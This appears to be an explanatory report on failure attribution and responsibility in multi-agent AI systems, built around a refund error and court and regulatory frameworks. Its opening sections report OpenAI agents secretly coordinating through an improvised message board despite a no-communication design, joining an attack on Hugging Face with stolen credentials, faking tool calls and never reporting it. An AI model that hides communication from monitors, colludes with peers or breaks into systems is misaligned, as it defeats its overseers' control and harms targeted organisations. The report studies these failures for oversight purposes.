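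People had warnings before the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that agents had left each other notes during training in May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. They misjudged how serious the hidden channel was.

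The board later made the agents' cooperation easier to reconstruct because it held most of their messages, but the investigation was still difficult. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on AI agents, often arranged in large trees of sub-agents, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. METR found that these reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the action was malicious. The investigators had to trust much of what they could not check, as an orchestrator does when it reads its sub-agents' reports.

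The agents' own records were not fully reliable either. Agents had faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique.

Training for hierarchies may have contributed to the incident. OpenAI trains its models to launch sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. During training, some agents also learned to use improvised channels when that tool was switched off, and training rewarded them for it. OpenAI believes the habit developed from practice with the official tool, where cooperation helps. If so, a company can't assume that a model trained to work as a sub-agent will cooperate only with its caller.

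Anderson concludes that safe agents do not necessarily make a safe group. Some agents justified continuing the attack on the grounds that their peers were already taking part, and as of late August there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop it. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model from their own, ideally one from another family. He also warns that training agents to resist their peers' influence may make them more likely to fight those peers, as in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks, so secret cooperation is not the only danger.

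The incident is weak evidence about ordinary products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reports that the models ran with reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. Anderson also notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the group worsened its members' behavior.

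It is much stronger evidence that a diagram of which agents may communicate does not establish which ones do. OpenAI's design allowed no communication between these agents, which is stricter than any hierarchy, and about 1,200 of them communicated anyway. Agents can also coordinate without a message board. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents acting as competing sellers could not message each other but still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list.

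The company's chart would show the billing agent and the refund agent connected only through the orchestrator. But if both can edit the customer's file, the billing agent could write "refund 4000" there, and the refund agent could act on it without any message from the orchestrator. To find out whether this happens, the company would have to log what each agent reads and writes in shared storage and look for text that passes from one to the other. If the two agents don't need to share the file, the company can close this channel by giving the billing agent read-only access.

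## Finding which agent failed and who is responsible

The company that refunded $4,000 instead of $40 needs to know which step went wrong so its engineers can fix it. It also needs to know which person or organisation must explain the mistake and bear the loss, which is $3,960 unless the customer returns the money. Finding the cause does not settle who is responsible, because the billing agent may have caused the error but cannot repay anyone.

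### The step that decided the failure

Researchers call the search for the cause failure attribution. Given the log of a failed task, they try to name the agent and the step that decided the outcome. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the standard definition, which is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that succeeds. Let τᵢ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step i. Step i is decisive if the actual run failed and Z(τᵢ) = 0. Several steps may pass this test, so researchers by convention choose the earliest:

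i* = min { i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }

Any of the three agents could have prevented the loss in the billing case. The billing agent could have reported "4000 cents". The orchestrator could have asked for the unit before passing the number on. The refund agent could have compared the amount with the invoice before paying.

The convention seems to select the billing agent, because its mistake came before the others'. But the orchestrator had already written the task "Find the overcharge". If the orchestrator had asked for an amount and a currency, the billing agent would probably have given both. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts only steps that are themselves erroneous, so under its version the blame depends on whether a vague task description is an error.

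The definition also covers only the agents' actions. Somebody built a payment function that accepts a number without a currency, and there was no limit on refunds. Requiring a currency or limiting refunds would have prevented the loss, but neither design decision is a step in the log.

Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the log whether a step was decisive. Suppose the orchestrator would have written "Refund 4000" even if the billing agent had correctly reported "4000 cents". Correcting the billing agent's report would then not have changed the refund, and the earliest decisive step would be the orchestrator's message. The log of the actual run would be the same whether or not the orchestrator would have dropped the unit.

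### Whether experts agree

For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two and 56.1% by only one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. An expert who expected them to search the web first blamed a different step from one who thought they could start by writing code. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many reviewers blame them.

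*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much closer agreement. Three annotators reviewed 400 failed runs from τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and their agreement score was 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 86 programming runs, which averaged 120 steps, the score was 0.67. The annotators had to choose one step, the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, and ignore mistakes that the agents later repaired. In the study by In and colleagues, experts could mark as many steps as they liked. The clearer rule probably explains much of the difference, although the tasks also differed.

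For repairs, the company doesn't need a single culprit. Requiring a currency in every report, task and payment would protect it at three points.

### The starting point in 2025

Who&When, a 2025 project that shaped this research, is a collection of 184 failed runs, each labelled with the agent and step that experts blamed. People designed the agent teams in 58 of the runs, and a program assembled them in the other 126. Liao and colleagues list results for a language model that reads the whole log. It named the right agent in 48% of the runs with human-designed teams and 60% of the others, but the exact step in only 5% and 16%. Random guessing finds the step 4% and 19% of the time, so the model did worse than chance on the program-assembled teams.

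The other project, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by Cemri and colleagues, classifies failures without locating them. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it organises 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups that contain them:

- System design issues include violations of the task specification and missing conditions for stopping.
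- Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination, such as ignoring another agent's input.
- Task verification covers checks that are missing, insufficient or wrong.

The refund of 4000 fits all three. No specification required a currency, the refund agent did not ask for one, and no agent compared the payment with the invoice. But classifying the failure with MAST does not identify the agent to blame.

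A label of this kind also can't show that the problem it names caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) notes that the MAST study often found verification failures in successful runs too. If the company's agents never compare payments with invoices, that check will be missing from the records of correct refunds as well as wrong ones.

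### Methods from 2026

Newer methods try to separate an error from its later effects. Liao and colleagues' EMFA starts at the wrong final answer and traces back through the steps that supplied its information. It then works forward, marking where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It also looks for agents repeating themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. The full method found the exact step in 32.8% of the hand-designed runs, compared with only 1.7% without the tracing.

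DeFA also maps how later steps use earlier ones. It divides a long log into segments and analyzes each in full alongside summaries of the rest. In one case, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent omitted *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, and a later step reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA traced the error to the agent that misread the table, as the human annotators had.

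*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each step by its words and word fragments, without using a language model. The program first learns from labelled failures how the blamed step differs from others in the same run. It then takes about nine milliseconds to score a run on an ordinary processor.

The table separates natural failures, which agents produced on their own, from errors that researchers planted.

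| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA | 58 natural, hand-designed team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA | 126 natural, assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| DeFA | The same 184 together | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | 300 planted | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute | 6,257 planted | 85.1% | 90.9% |
| RecordRoute | 218 other natural failures | Not given | 27.1% |

EMFA ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than the GLM-5.2 used for these DeFA scores, so the table does not show which method is better. But the newer model alone does not explain DeFA's result, since GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 17.9% of the 184 runs when it simply read the whole log.

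Even DeFA identified the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the natural failures and the wrong step in nearly half. It came within three steps of the right one 72% of the time, which is useful in a run of a hundred steps but hardly narrows the search in the billing case, whose trace has only five spans. It was worse at identifying the type of error, which it got right in 41% of the planted failures.

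These tools may be more useful for suggesting a few likely steps than for identifying a single one. On 126 natural failures, RecordRoute's first choice was right 37% of the time, but its top three included the right step 78% of the time. An engineer could check those three steps against the invoice and the payment record.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

When researchers plant an error, they know what caused the failure. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures made this way. For each one, the researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then introduced an error.

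In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that planting errors this way can leave clues to where they are. In ALFAgent, one of the agent systems, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the planted error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. A simple classifier found every error in ALFAgent and 95% in another system. Because it read each step in isolation, it could not have detected, for instance, that an agent's claim to have found a book contradicted an earlier step.

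Models trained on such data can learn to spot the clues instead of the errors. Xu and Gao trained two small models on ALFAgent's labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the errors, those scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9 points. On a different benchmark, a classifier that read only the words of the current step found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones.

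RecordRoute also relies on wording and was trained on *Who&When Pro*, so some of its 90.9% may come from similar clues. It still scored 86.8% after Duan and colleagues masked the words that carry the content. On agent frameworks absent from its training, however, it found 49.0% of the errors across all runs, about the same as always choosing the last step (49.4%). Before using an attribution tool, a company should test it on its own past failures whose causes it already knows.

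### What the investigator needs to see

Attribution also depends on what the log includes. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) explains that Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they read. It leaves out each agent's instructions, its settings and the exact history it was given. Running the same methods on full records improved accuracy by up to 76.5%.

In the billing case, a log of outputs would show that the refund agent paid $4,000, but not whether the invoice was in its context window. If the invoice was there, the refund agent overlooked it; otherwise, the orchestrator failed to pass it on.

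An investigator may also need to run code and tests. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a language model that can do both while it investigates failed programming tasks. Its best version agreed with human reviewers almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.83 compared with 0.93, where 1 is again perfect agreement). Weaker models tended to attribute failures to a defect in the task when the agent was at fault. A weak investigator might attribute a failure to the invoice system storing amounts in cents, which is ordinary practice.

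### Rerunning the case

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about what caused a failure requires an experiment. Engineers restore the system to a point before the suspected step, change only the history the agent sees, and let the system continue.

For the refund, they would restore the orchestrator to the moment before it read the billing agent's report and connect it to a test version of the payment function. They could run it 100 times with the original "4000" and 100 times with "4000 cents", since agents behave differently from one run to the next. If the agents request $4,000 in 90 runs with the original report and in 5 with the corrected one, the missing unit raised the error rate by 85 percentage points. If the rate is 90% with both reports, the orchestrator would have lost the unit even if the billing agent had included it.

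The experiment has to begin before the payment. If the ledger already shows $4,000 but the edited history shows $40, the agents face a contradiction that never occurred in the real case.

Restoring a system exactly is hard because a saved state can leave out information that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence, and adding it removed the differences. None of the differences had changed the final result, so checking outcomes alone would not have revealed the problem.

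Experiments that restore a working state and continue the same agent are rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had language models classify 41 papers on agent failures in two separate passes. One pass found one paper with such an experiment, and the other found three. EMFA and DeFA instead use a model to judge what would have happened. The labels in Who&When also come from expert judgement, so a high score on it means agreement with experts, who could be wrong about the cause.

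If the refund agent belongs to a payment firm, the company may be unable to rerun it. The company could test its own orchestrator and billing agent, but would need the payment firm's cooperation to test the refund agent.

### From the agent to its operator

Responsibility falls on people and organisations, not on the agents they use. When one agent calls another as a tool, the obvious candidate is the organisation that runs the calling agent, because it chose the sub-agent, decided what it could do and acted on its report.

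In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia applied this reasoning when it held Air Canada responsible after the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision concerned a small claim and a single chatbot, and does not bind other courts. If others follow it, the billing customer can complain to the company without finding out which agent made the mistake.

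The label "tool" is a weak basis for assigning blame. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, which suits a peer better than a tool. But a few lines of code can make a peer look like a tool, so if responsibility depended on the interface, a company could change who is responsible for mistakes by rewriting that code. It makes more sense to ask who chose to use the agent, who could have prevented the error and who profited from the arrangement.

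These criteria may conflict when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose the payment firm's agent receives "Refund 4000" and pays $4,000. The company can argue that a payment service should insist on a currency, and the firm can reply that it carried out its client's request. The firm controls the model and the checks its agent uses, while the company controls the request and holds the invoice.

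Most of the evidence about failures has little bearing on this situation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST came from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When agents have private information and different principals, the same act can serve one principal loyally and be a failure for another. For example, the payment firm's agent might hold back a refund and refuse to explain why, which would protect the firm's fraud rules but leave the company unable to answer its customer.

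The customer should still be able to complain to the company that sent the bill. The company can then try to recover its loss from the payment firm.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one official responsible for the result of a decision when many contributed to it. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems. Blame normally depends on what a person knew and could control, and each person involved in such a system has only part of the knowledge and control.

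Several decisions contributed to the $4,000 refund. One engineer stored invoices in cents, and another wrote a payment function that took amounts in dollars. A third wrote the billing agent's instructions, a manager launched the system without a refund limit, and a model developer supplied the models. Most of these decisions look reasonable on their own. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues more generally that components can interact to cause an accident even when each works as designed.

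Agents can make the problem worse by passing requests on without question. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. If agent A delegates to B and B to C, a misunderstanding can pass from A to C because no single request breaks a rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person. A refund agent that asked what unit the 4000 was in would have prevented the loss. Such agents would make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to be responsible for those that remained.

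Inside one company the problem is manageable, because the company as a whole answers to the customer and its managers can decide who should have prevented the error. The system's designers are better candidates for that responsibility than the agent that made the mistake. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes MAST's conclusion that better models will not remove all these failures, because even capable individuals can fail badly in a flawed organisation. When a chain spans several companies, no manager has authority over all of it.

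### Proposals for assigning responsibility

A company can name one person as the owner of each chain. For refunds, this might be the head of customer accounts, who would approve the agents' limits, receive warnings and investigate complaints. The owner needs the power to change or stop every agent in the chain, or they will be blamed for failures they could not prevent. Having the owner approve individual actions is not enough, because of the risk of approval fatigue.

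Agent identifiers would help people outside a company find the owner of one of its agents. Delegated credentials can already show which agent requested a payment and for which customer. An identifier could also link the agent to a registered company and a contact who must respond to complaints. It would have to be hard to forge, because agents may disguise their work as another agent's. Even a reliable identifier would not show whether the agent acted wrongly.

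Contracts between operators can settle many disputes in advance. The company and the payment firm could agree that every request must include a currency and an invoice number. The firm would bear the loss if it paid a request without them, and the company would bear it if it supplied a wrong amount. The contract could also require the firm to keep its logs and help rerun a disputed case. Tomašev and colleagues note that for high-stakes tasks, the costs of monitoring and negotiation may make a human worker cheaper than an agent. A contract also binds only those who signed it, so it gives the company no direct claim against the payment firm's supplier.

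The contract could also limit onward delegation to that supplier. It could forbid the payment firm's agent from passing the work on without permission, or allow it only if the firm takes responsibility for whatever its supplier does. Tomašev and colleagues call such limits "liability firebreaks" and say that irreversible tasks, such as financial trades, need stricter ones than reversible tasks.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already has a similar rule. Under Article 28, a firm that processes personal data for a client needs the client's authorisation to bring in another processor, and remains fully liable to the client if that processor breaks its data protection duties. The rule covers only those duties, so it would not determine who pays for a wrong refund. But it shows that the law can hold one party in a chain responsible without anyone having to work out which party failed.

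### What law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work. A company that builds a refund agent on another firm's model and runs it would probably be both.

The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it record events automatically. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that assesses customers' credit usually is.

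These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026).

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its AI tools and components, covering the information and technical access it needs. This works if the company chooses its payment firm in advance, but less well if an orchestrator finds an outside agent by reading its agent card and sends it work minutes later. The Act does not specify whether agents from several companies that work on one request form one system or several. A deployer's duty to keep logs covers only those it controls, which would not include the payment firm's records. The Act also does not specify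 who must compensate whom for a mistaken payment.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. It recommends that organisations allocate responsibilities among their staff and with outside suppliers, but it does not specify how several companies should divide a loss to which all their agents contributed.

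A lawsuit in California may test how far a developer is responsible for what its agents do. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has ruled on this claim.

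Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, but the state's argument concerns what OpenAI should have foreseen and prevented. If a court accepts that argument, the state may not need to show which agent took the decisive step. The case would not settle how to divide responsibility between companies, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents.
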